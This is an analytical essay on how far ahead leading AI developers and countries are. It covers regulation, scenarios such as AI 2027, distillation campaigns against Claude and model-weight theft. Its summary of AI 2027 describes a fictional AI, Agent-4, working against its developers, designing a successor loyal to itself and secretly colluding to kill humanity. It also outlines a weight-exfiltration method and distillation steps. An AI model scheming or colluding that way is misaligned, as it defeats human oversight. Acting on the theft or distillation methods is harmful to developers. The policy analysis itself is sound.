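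Outside evaluators could learn more than the public record shows if they get access early enough. Before deploying Astra, OpenAI promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model's hacking skills. Such tests happen only when a developer plans a release, so they would miss a model meant for internal use. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators permanently, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could in principle see internal models from the start. Both commitments are voluntary. So is the promise to "self-police" that leading technology executives made at the White House, which Tom's Hardware describes in *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

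The law requires much less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. As passed, it requires the largest developers to send a state office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This rule is the one most directly aimed at private models, but the summaries cover risk rather than the size of a lead, and they are exempt from public-records requests. New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier AI, does not take effect until January 2027. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes a threshold of training compute. However, the Act applies to models on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that is kept inside an American laboratory.

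Governments have some power over what developers release. Export controls interrupted access to Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations only after the US government approved. Parts of the executive branch evidently knew about the model and could stop its distribution. Members of Congress seem to have been less well informed. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* says that after the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar argued that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm.

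Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) recommends that developers share information about their models' capabilities and their use of compute, and give several independent parties access to the models themselves. The second measure would also prevent exclusive access, in which only a few people can use the most capable systems. Even evaluators with full access might underestimate a model. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when developers are testing them, and he told reporters at Astra's launch that understanding exactly what a model can do gets harder as it becomes more capable.

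## What leads do scenarios of advanced AI assume?

Anyone who writes a scenario about superintelligence has to assume how far ahead the leader is, though outsiders can't measure this exactly. The most detailed scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025), a month-by-month story that presents its five authors' best guess about the near future. Two other well-known works recommend a lead instead of predicting one. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner wanted an alliance of democracies to be about two years ahead of China. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) sets a goal of 12 to 24 months.

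| Scenario | Who leads whom | Lead | Reason given | Effect on the ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, companies | Top US company over other US companies | 3 to 9 months | Its AI speeds up its own research | Rivals can't keep up, and in one ending the government closes their projects |
| *AI 2027*, before the theft | Top US company over Chinese project | About 6 months | China is short of chips | China steals a model |
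| *AI 2027*, "race" ending | Same | 2 months, then 3 | Theft narrows the gap, then compute widens it | The leader refuses to pause, and AI kills humanity |
| *AI 2027*, "slowdown" ending | Same | 2 months, then none, then a small lead | Safety work uses up the lead, and extra compute rebuilds it | Humans keep control, through a small committee |
| Situational Awareness | Democracies over China | About 2 years (goal) | Secure laboratories and more compute | Time for safety work, then a deal with China |
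| Anthropic, scenario one | US over China | 12 to 24 months (goal) | Tighter limits on chips and distillation | Democracies set the rules for AI |
| Anthropic, scenario two | US over China | A few months | The limits stay loose | China competes on price and adoption |

### One company in front

In *AI 2027*, the leader is OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and the other companies are 3 to 9 months behind it. The scenario gives no evidence for that range, but it does give a reason for the gap to grow. OpenBrain uses its AI to improve its algorithms, the methods that turn compute into ability. In early 2026 this makes its algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. The multiplier reaches 3 in January 2027, 25 in August and about 50 in September. Its competitors have weaker AI, so they get less help. In July 2027 they release models that approach what OpenBrain had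 in January, and they ask the government to slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain already has the President's support.

One critic objected that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are much closer together than the scenario assumes, with its single leader at least three months ahead of everyone else. The critic expected them to stay close because researchers change employers, talk at parties and publish results. One of the scenario's authors replied that their tabletop exercises do treat the companies separately. The author had also come to think, over the previous six months, that the race was closer than the scenario assumed, but still considered a single leader a reasonable guess, expecting regression to the mean to give one company a lead of a couple of months again within a few years.

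The measured lags fit the scenario's range of 3 to 9 months for most of the other companies, but they support the critic about the runner-up. On the ECI in September 2026, OpenAI was level with Anthropic, while Google, xAI and Meta were six or seven months behind. A lead of a couple of months over the nearest rival would not be unusual, but no model since GPT-4 has stayed on top for much longer than three months, so the scenario's smallest lead is close to the longest that any recent model has held.

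A close second company would change the plot considerably. In the story, OpenBrain's managers and a few officials can decide whether the United States pauses, because no other American company could overtake OpenBrain if it stopped. If two companies were level, a pause by one would put the other ahead, so the government would have to restrain both. Neither company could count on being the only supplier of the best AI to the army or the President.

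### Six months ahead of China

In AI 2027, the fictional Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models in mid-2026. AI 2027 bases this lag on the gap between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which came out a month after o1 and was competitive with it. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the true gap was wider than a month because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months, and so presumably had a model as good as R1 some time before it released o1.

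This is only half of the correction for private models, because it leaves out any delay at DeepSeek, which would shorten the lag again.

Even so, six months was a good forecast. Chinese models trailed by about four to eight months on the ECI in 2026, although the ECI covers only public models and the scenario also includes OpenBrain's private ones.

DeepCent lags mainly because it is short of chips. In mid-2026 China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, which comes from smuggled chips, older chips bought legally, and domestic chips about three years behind the best. The government responds by merging the country's AI companies into one project around DeepCent. By August 2027 China's share has fallen to 10 percent, compared with 20 percent for OpenBrain and 70 percent for all American companies together, but the merged project now uses almost all of China's compute.

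### What the theft changes

In the scenario "AI 2027", China's leaders have to decide when to steal OpenBrain's model. They expect only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and tighten its security. Waiting would get them a stronger model, but OpenBrain's security may become too good to break by then. They wait until February 2027 and take Agent-2, which can triple the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research.

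In the theft that *AI 2027* describes, the attackers use an insider's credentials to gain administrator access to the servers that run the model. They copy about 4 percent of the model from each of about 25 servers, in pieces of around 100 gigabytes, slowly enough to avoid a conspicuous spike in traffic. They also extract the encryption keys so that they can read the weights. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours.

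DeepCent now has OpenBrain's model but only half as much compute. Its chips are also of mixed types and hard to use together, although Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the stolen model to help fix most of that problem within a month or two. By August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and working at half its pace.

These last two figures are consistent. OpenBrain's research multiplier rises from 3 in January to 25 in August, doubling about every 2.3 months. If DeepCent starts level with OpenBrain in February and advances half as fast from then on, it will have made half as much progress by August. But because OpenBrain's progress keeps accelerating, OpenBrain passed that point only 1.8 months earlier. The calculation leaves out growth in compute, but it shows that a rival can be much slower than the leader and still be only two months behind.

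The lag falls from six months to two during the story, yet the gap in capability widens. With a multiplier of 1.5, six months of OpenBrain's work in 2026 are worth at most nine months of algorithmic progress by humans alone. The multiplier is 10 in June 2027 and 25 in August, so the two months between those dates are worth between 20 and 50 months. AI 2027 estimates that algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from growth in compute, which AI doesn't speed up. Allowing for that, the six-month lag amounts to about seven months of ordinary progress, and the two-month lag to between 11 and 26.

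DeepCent's two-month lag depends on how fast AI progresses in the scenario. AI 2027 treats it as plausible that the developments of 2027 could take up to five times as long, or happen five times as fast. If everything took five times as long and DeepCent still worked at half of OpenBrain's pace, the same gap in capability would correspond to a lag of about nine months. The two-month figure therefore follows from the assumption of very fast progress and is not a separate forecast of how close China will be.

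### Why only one theft?

Whether to have China steal a second model in AI 2027 was "a toss up", according to one author, who later explained from memory why the scenario left it out. OpenBrain and the American security services could quickly make another theft much harder and slower, and China was only two or three months behind through 2027, so a second theft would not have been worth it.

The first reason rests on how long it would take to steal Agent-3, the model after Agent-2. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario, OpenBrain closes many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres, so copying the model's file of about 10 terabytes would take more than three months. That is half the time between Agent-3 and Agent-4, so the model would already be going out of date when the thief received it. They admit that this measure alone would not stop an operation with a billion-dollar budget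 and a thousand experts. The United States would rely on its spies to warn of such an operation.

The second reason is hard to reconcile with the scenario's own numbers. By August 2027, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in two months as ordinary research would make in years, so a newer model would be extremely valuable. The Chinese leaders in the story recognise this, and some suggest trying again, perhaps by physically infiltrating a data centre.

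A researcher who commented on the scenario before its release doubted the assumption of a single theft. The researcher thought China would probably have stolen the results of post-training (the later stage of training that teaches a model particular skills) from Agent-3 or Agent-4, and probably the full weights as well. Limits on how fast data can leave a building protect a model less if developers move towards smaller models or if a thief can compress what matters, for instance through distillation. A second theft in the summer of 2027 would have left OpenBrain with almost no lead in October, when the story divides into its two endings.

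AI 2027 also makes an uncertain assumption that matters as much, that the two countries' attempts to sabotage each other roughly cancel out. American cyberattacks on DeepCent do little immediate damage after the theft because China has cut its main site off from outside networks. If attacking were easier than defending, both projects could slow down considerably, and the lead would depend partly on which country was better at sabotage.

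### Two endings from the same lead

In the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs in September 2027 that Agent-4 is working against them, and they want to stop using it until they understand what is wrong. Their opponents say that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind, so a pause could give China the lead. A joint committee of managers and government officials votes 6–4 to pause in one ending and 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the other.

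In the "race" ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 in use. By November the lead over DeepCent has grown to three months, and China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's managers see no reason to stop while they are winning, and the President agrees. Meanwhile, Agent-4 has designed a successor that serves Agent-4's aims. American and Chinese AI systems later make a secret bargain behind a public peace agreement, and in 2030 the joint system they created kills humanity. The three-month lead is enough to make the United States turn down the treaty, but Americans gain nothing lasting from the lead because they don't control their AI.

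In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a less capable model whose reasoning humans can read. The new model makes research about 20 times as fast, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. By December DeepCent has caught up, so the two-month lead gave OpenBrain roughly two months to proceed cautiously.

OpenBrain then recovers because of its compute. In November the President closes the AI projects of five other American companies and has most of their compute sold to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's share. By February 2028 its AI speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's, and American cyberattacks are slowing the Chinese project by 40 percent. The United States therefore has the stronger position when the two sides' AI systems negotiate a treaty that summer. Humans stay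 in charge, but a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls the most capable AI.

Both endings start from the same two-month lead, so we can't learn from comparing them what a six-month lead would have changed. The "race" ending, written first, is the course of events that seemed most plausible to the writers. They then looked for the most likely way humans could stay in control from the same starting point. Kokotajlo and Lifland found this harder, because they were steering a difficult situation towards a good outcome. The transfer of compute is part of that steering and relies on the heads of the five companies accepting token payments and not going to court, in exchange for places in the new organisation. This may be possible, but it isn't evidence that a leader who uses its lead to work on safety will regain that lead.

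### The leads that policy writers want

Aschenbrenner considered a two-month lead useless for safety. He thought developers might have to stop for about six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure they could control their systems. A developer two months ahead would lose first place by stopping that long, while one two years ahead would still have a lead of 18 months. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he wanted it to offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence.

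He thought a lead much shorter than two years, even one of only months, could be decisive if progress were fast enough. His two-year figure is therefore based on how much time safety work needs, and someone who expects that work to go faster could accept a shorter lead. The largest lag that Epoch AI has measured between American and Chinese models was 14 months, well short of two years.

Aschenbrenner was more confident about which way the gap would move. He expected that, if nothing interfered, Western laboratories would within a few years have algorithms so much better that the advantage would be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. He also expected China to steal those algorithms, and so match American abilities, unless the laboratories quickly improved their security. The measured lag showed no trend in 2026, so two years later neither had clearly happened.

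Anthropic asks for a similar lead, but bases its argument mainly on chips. Its paper puts the current American lead at "at least several months" and argues that China would be much further behind if it could not smuggle American chips, rent them in data centres abroad, or distil American models. In the first of the paper's two scenarios for 2028, the United States has closed these routes and its lead is 12 to 24 months and growing. China does not match the new American abilities of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to set international rules for AI.

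A lead of 12 to 24 months would be much larger than the American lead in 2026. At the current rate of 14 ECI points a year, it would amount to 14 to 28 points. In September 2026, the American record was 162.5 and the best Chinese model scored 157.3. If the lead had been 14 to 28 points, the best Chinese model would have scored between about 134 and 148, below GPT-5, which was already a year old.

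The gap would also have to widen quickly. Suppose China was six months behind when the paper came out in May 2026. For the gap to reach 12 months by the start of 2028, Chinese developers would have to make only 14 months' worth of American progress in 20 months, or about 70 percent of the American pace. This seems possible if chips are the bottleneck. For the gap to reach 24 months by then, they would have to make only two months' worth of progress. Even if the deadline is the end of 2028, a 24-month gap would require them to advance at less than half the American pace for more than two and a half years.

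According to one forecast the paper cites, Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Another study estimates that with stricter controls America would have about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector, compared with seven times in *AI 2027*. Anthropic argues that more compute also leads to better algorithms, because developers can run more experiments. But the paper doesn't calculate how an elevenfold advantage in compute becomes a lead of 12 to 24 months. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* had pointed out a year earlier that a roughly tenfold advantage had not produced a durable lead. Anthropic would answer that smuggling and distillation had cancelled much of that advantage, but nobody can test this properly while both continue.

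ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of a newsletter about Chinese AI, is harsher. It compares the company's writing on China to religious dogma, with unquestioned beliefs and an unwillingness to consider contrary evidence. The criticism is reasonable when applied to the size of the lead, but unfair to the part of the paper about chips, which gives evidence that others can check. The policies Anthropic recommends would also hold back some of its competitors, and this commercial interest gives readers good reason to want the missing calculation.

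### When nobody is clearly ahead

In Anthropic's second scenario, Chinese models are "only a few months behind" American ones in 2028. Anthropic calls this neck-and-neck, but the gap is similar to the lead of at least several months that the paper says Americans have in 2026. Americans could therefore reach this scenario without losing any of their present lead. In Anthropic's account, the outcome is bad for them because China uses its slightly weaker AI more widely. The government pushes companies and the army to adopt it quickly, Chinese hackers keep their access to important American systems, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres and good-enough models to much of the world.

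*AI 2027* also has a period without a leader, in December 2027 of the "slowdown" ending. The United States and China have AI of about the same ability, but the United States has the advantage because OpenBrain has five times the compute. The Chinese government fears that this will soon give the United States a permanent lead, and considers going to war if it can't get both sides to slow down.

The two scenarios differ on what decides the contest once the models are equally good. In *AI 2027*, AI does all the research by then, so the side with more chips improves its models faster and the tie cannot last. In Anthropic's second scenario, China has obtained enough American compute to stay close, and the advantage goes to whoever adopts AI fastest and sells it most cheaply. Countries with equally good models therefore do not necessarily have equal power. Whether the country with more chips or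 the one with faster adoption gains the advantage depends largely on how much of AI research can be automated.

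## How much of the gap can imitation and distillation close?

In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute could get enough out of each chip to compete at the frontier. Many Chinese and open-weight developers are in roughly that position. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

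A method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, and a new method makes each unit of compute e_L times as productive for the leader and e_F times as productive for the follower. The effective gap is then R × e_L/e_F. If R is 10 and the method triples the productivity of both developers' compute, the gap is still 10. If it quadruples the productivity of the follower's compute and doesn't change the leader's, the gap falls to 2.5.

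Epoch AI applied this test to three things a follower can do: invent better methods, copy the leader's methods, and train on the outputs of the leader's models. Only invention can take a follower past the leader, though a follower that has caught up by copying needs a smaller invention to get ahead.

### Inventing better methods

A shortage of chips gives researchers a strong reason to save compute. DeepSeek, for example, found ways to reduce the memory a model needs while it runs and the compute needed for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. A small developer may also be more willing to try a risky idea, because a failed training run costs the leader many times as much.

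But researchers need compute to find out which ideas work. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so a developer with ten times as much can test far more ideas, and on larger models. The leaders also pay better. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most of the biggest advances have come from companies with plenty of compute. OpenAI, for example, introduced reasoning models.

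Even when a follower makes a discovery, the leader may gain more from it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a 2025 paper which argued that a few methods account for most of the apparent gains in training efficiency, and that these methods bring larger savings to developers that use more compute. If that is right, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute gets less from the same published idea. Epoch AI concluded that invention probably favours the leaders, and nothing in DeepSeek's record clearly contradicts this.

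### Copying the leader's methods

Copying a method costs less than inventing it because the follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. After DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 showed that AI could predict the shapes of proteins accurately, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. The team knew the outline of DeepMind's design but not the details of the architecture or the training. Its system, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80 percent on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute.

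Several developers also had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth as much compute as o1, although its figure for o1 is a guess.

These cases show that secrecy about a method doesn't protect a lead for long, but not that copying closes a tenfold gap in compute, because the leaders copy too. They read academic papers and can examine any open-weight model. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If this is true, one of the fastest imitators was a company with plenty of compute.

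A follower also has to make the copied method work. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need to do research. Even a follower that understood the leader's method on the day of release would need time to train a model with it. Epoch AI assumes this would take three months, and at the 2026 pace the frontier would advance by another 3.5 ECI points in that time.

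### Training on the leader's outputs

Distillation passes Epoch AI's test better than the other two methods, because only a follower has a stronger model to learn from. In its original form, distillation trains a "student" model to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives token x the probability p_T(x) and the student gives it p_S(x), training reduces Σ p_T(x) ln[p_T(x)/p_S(x)], which is zero when the two models' probabilities match. Customers of a commercial model usually see only the text it writes, so a rival instead trains its student to give that text a high probability, which AI developers now also call distillation.

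The rival starts with a model it has already trained on a large body of text. It collects prompts that require the skill it wants, such as fixing software bugs, and sends them to the teacher. It saves the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if it is visible. It then discards answers that are wrong or badly written and trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time. The reasoning is especially valuable because the student can learn steps that also work on other problems.

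DeepSeek tried this with R1 as the teacher and several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models as students. It used 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in all. The table shows the results on three tests. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA asks difficult multiple-choice science questions. A model's size is the number of parameters, or weights, it uses for each token.

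| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

MATH is nearly saturated, which makes the students look better than they are. The smallest student got six times as many problems wrong as R1. GPQA is more revealing, though its questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25 percent. The largest student kept about 80 percent of R1's advantage over guessing, and the smallest kept 19 percent.

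Epoch AI estimated how much compute distillation saves by comparing the distilled models with models that reach the same scores without it. Distillation reduced the compute needed for pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text, severalfold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH. This difference suggests that the saving depends heavily on the skill being tested.

There is less evidence about broader ability. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but other improvements contributed to that result. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. This seems reasonable, but it is a judgement based on a few dissimilar cases, and it would not be surprising if distillation cut the compute needed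 for the skills a follower cares about most by a factor of ten.

### The campaigns against Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers reached it through resellers that run thousands of accounts at once and replace any that Anthropic bans. Anthropic used network addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies to attribute the traffic to the three developers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

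Anthropic has since reported much larger numbers in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers seven Chinese developers. One of them, SenseTime, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. The table gives counts for the six developers that have one.

| Developer | Exchanges in the February statement | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million (May to July) |
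| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | – | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |

Assuming about 10,000 tokens per exchange, Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens by February, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used in distilling R1. On the same assumption, Alibaba's total would be 1.5 trillion.

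Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models', and saved exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, so some customers who were impressed by Kimi may have been reading Claude's answers.

The US government supports the accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese developers and calls distillation the core of their strategy. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's claim that training its V3 model cost $5.6 million, because that figure leaves out what it would have cost to obtain the distilled data in other ways.

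The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, seven months after R1 came out, so it can't have been used to train the original R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models.

China has publicly rejected the American claims and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) placed the February accusation within a long argument over where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. American developers routinely distil their own models, and Tom's Hardware relays a report that one of them, Thinking Machines, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. But Moonshot publishes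 that model's weights, so anyone can use it without false accounts or stolen payment cards.

How much the campaigns helped is harder to establish. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, an American think tank on technology and national security, cautions that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's counts and that benchmark scores can't separate the effects of distillation from those of Chinese engineering. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, because large gains from distillation would support its case for export controls on chips.

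Anthropic's counts of distillation activity rose more than tenfold between February and September, yet the lag between American and Chinese models showed no clear trend in 2026. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and Chinese developers might have fallen further behind without the extra data. But if distillation were as powerful as the agencies suggest, such a large increase should probably have visibly narrowed the lag.

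### Can the leaders prevent it?

Anthropic's early defences mostly tried to detect distillation campaigns, through software that looks for suspicious patterns of requests, stricter identity checks, and exchanges of information with other companies. More recent defences make the outputs less useful for training a student model. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and newer models are harder to manipulate into revealing the rest.

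The government agencies go further and recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), a provider could also switch suspects to a weaker model without telling them. These measures might spoil a rival's training data, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing why.

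In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new methods had cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. The figure refers to tokens of Claude's reasoning, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic also claims that its filters wrongly flag less than 0.1 percent of requests. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that these are the company's own unaudited measurements and cover only its platform.

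Even a 99 percent reduction in exchanges may leave a large developer with enough data for distillation. One percent of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba is 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples that DeepSeek used to distil R1. The comparison is rough, because teaching a broad set of skills takes more data than teaching mathematics and science, and an exchange without the full reasoning is less useful. But Anthropic found that distillation can produce significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected.

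Distillers can also switch to models with weaker safeguards. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable 5, gave up because of Anthropic's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Anthropic reports that Z.ai chose these because it judged their safeguards to be weaker. A company's defences therefore do little to preserve its lead in a skill if a rival sells the same skill with less protection. Distillers can also get around the defences by buying records of conversations, because no filter can recall text that a customer already has.

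Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil its restricted models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. But a rival may not need those models to acquire the skills Anthropic is withholding. In Anthropic's research, distilling general reasoning helped a student model acquire dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the examples contained little about either subject.

### What a distilled model lacks

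A student can match its teacher on the skills in the training data but be much weaker on others. A smaller model can store less factual knowledge, which is one reason OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on questions that depend on recall. Epoch AI doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could have the same range of abilities. Followers who want all of a frontier model's abilities therefore need a large model of their own, and the compute to train it and run it for customers.

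Followers also have to do their own reinforcement learning. Examples from the leader's model show a student model what good work looks like, but Epoch AI, drawing on the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, argues that reasoning well in many different settings usually also requires a lot of practice, in which the student repeatedly attempts tasks, gets a score and adjusts. The leader's model can help with this. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers and Alibaba used it to help build practice environments. This reduces the work for the follower's engineers, but the student's millions of attempts still run on the follower's chips.

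Time also limits distillation, since nobody can distil a public model before its release. The delay may be shorter than Epoch AI's three-month training run implies, because a developer can add the public model's outputs late in training. The American agencies claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which came out 37 days after Fable 5. If they are right, Moonshot had at most 37 days to collect the data, train on it and prepare the release. Kimi K3 still scored 5.2 ECI points lower than Fable 5, the best public model.

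### Does compute decide who keeps up?

Epoch AI concluded that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and that greater efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues instead that nobody can monopolise the ideas behind AI, because they spread within months through papers, open models and researchers who change jobs. Few countries can get the enriched uranium they would need to build a nuclear weapon, even if they know how to build one, but AI chips are commercial products that are much harder to deny to a rival.

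Dotterrer disagrees less than it seems with people who expect a lasting American lead. They differ over whether the United States can keep its advantage in chips and put its AI to use quickly enough. He also thinks that compute matters, along with skilled engineers and how quickly an army or company adopts new systems. He writes that the recipe may be free, but "every organization still needs its own kitchen". If ideas spread freely, the leader and its rivals both have them, and a tenfold gap in compute is still tenfold by Epoch AI's test.

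A more serious challenge to Epoch AI comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The post estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls once somebody has reached it. For each of 13 scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the researcher identified the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and measured how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. Across the scores, the weighted average fall was about 60-fold a year and the median was 16-fold. After considering other evidence, the researcher settled on 20-fold, and gave an 80 percent chance that the true figure was between 2-fold and 200-fold.

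Most earlier estimates are far lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of about three- or fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a range from several-fold to tenfold or more, and adds that better training data may account for most of the gain. The MIRI estimate is higher partly because it includes the later stages of training and the benefits of distillation. Both help a follower reach an old frontier, but they are weaker evidence of how fast the frontier itself moves.

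Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in the comments that the method seemed unreliable because its rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. He also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. Removing both lowered the average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still thought the estimate was too high, partly because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks. But he agreed that threefold was too low, and his own forecast for one level of ability implied a fall of about 13-fold in a year.

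Two real models, both from Alibaba, show a similar fall in training compute. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold in a year.

A follower can quickly match each level the leader reaches and still never close the gap, because the leader keeps advancing. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of A each year, every developer's compute grows by a factor of g each year, and the leader always has R times as much as the follower. The follower then reaches each level ln R/ln(A × g) years after the leader. If R is 10 and compute triples every year, the lag is about 13 months when A is 3 and about 7 months when A is 20. In both cases, the lag stays constant for as long as the leader keeps its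 tenfold compute advantage.

The measured Chinese lag of about six months fits the higher rate better if the gap in training compute is tenfold. If the gap were only threefold, the lower rate would also give a lag of six months. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so we can't tell from this evidence which rate is right.

The same formula gives a rough version of the calculation missing from Anthropic's policy paper. With an elevenfold compute advantage, the American lead would be about 13 months at the lower rate and 7 at the higher one. The lower rate might be more accurate if American companies could stop distillation, since it comes mostly from estimates that leave distillation out. A 12-month lead is therefore conceivable under Anthropic's proposals. A 24-month lead would require an 81-fold compute advantage even at the lower rate.

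The gap in compute could move in either direction. Epoch AI expects little narrowing over the next two or three years, because export controls limit what Chinese developers can buy, Chinese chip production is hard to expand quickly, and American companies are spending enormous sums on building data centres. Dotterrer points out that in December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, when 18 of the world's 20 largest AI clusters relied mainly on chips of that generation. China also has more than twice the electricity-generating capacity of the United States. But in the formula, halving the compute gap from tenfold to fivefold would shorten the lag by only 30 percent.

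## Can espionage or departing staff erase a lead?

Besides imitating what the leader sells or publishes, a rival can steal from the company or hire its staff. It might gain the model weights, algorithmic secrets (unpublished methods that get more capability from the same compute), or the researchers' practical knowledge. Each of these shortens the rival's lag by a different amount and for a different length of time.

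### What the receiver gains

According to a report by RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, a thief with the leader's model weights and enough compute can run the model once they know its architecture, which the weights may reveal. RAND put the cost of running a frontier model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4.

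Stealing a model doesn't give the thief the leader's training data, software or chips. The thief can run only as many copies as its own compute allows, and it still has to work out how to train a better model. If the leader keeps advancing the frontier by 14 ECI points a year, the stolen model falls more than a point further behind every month.

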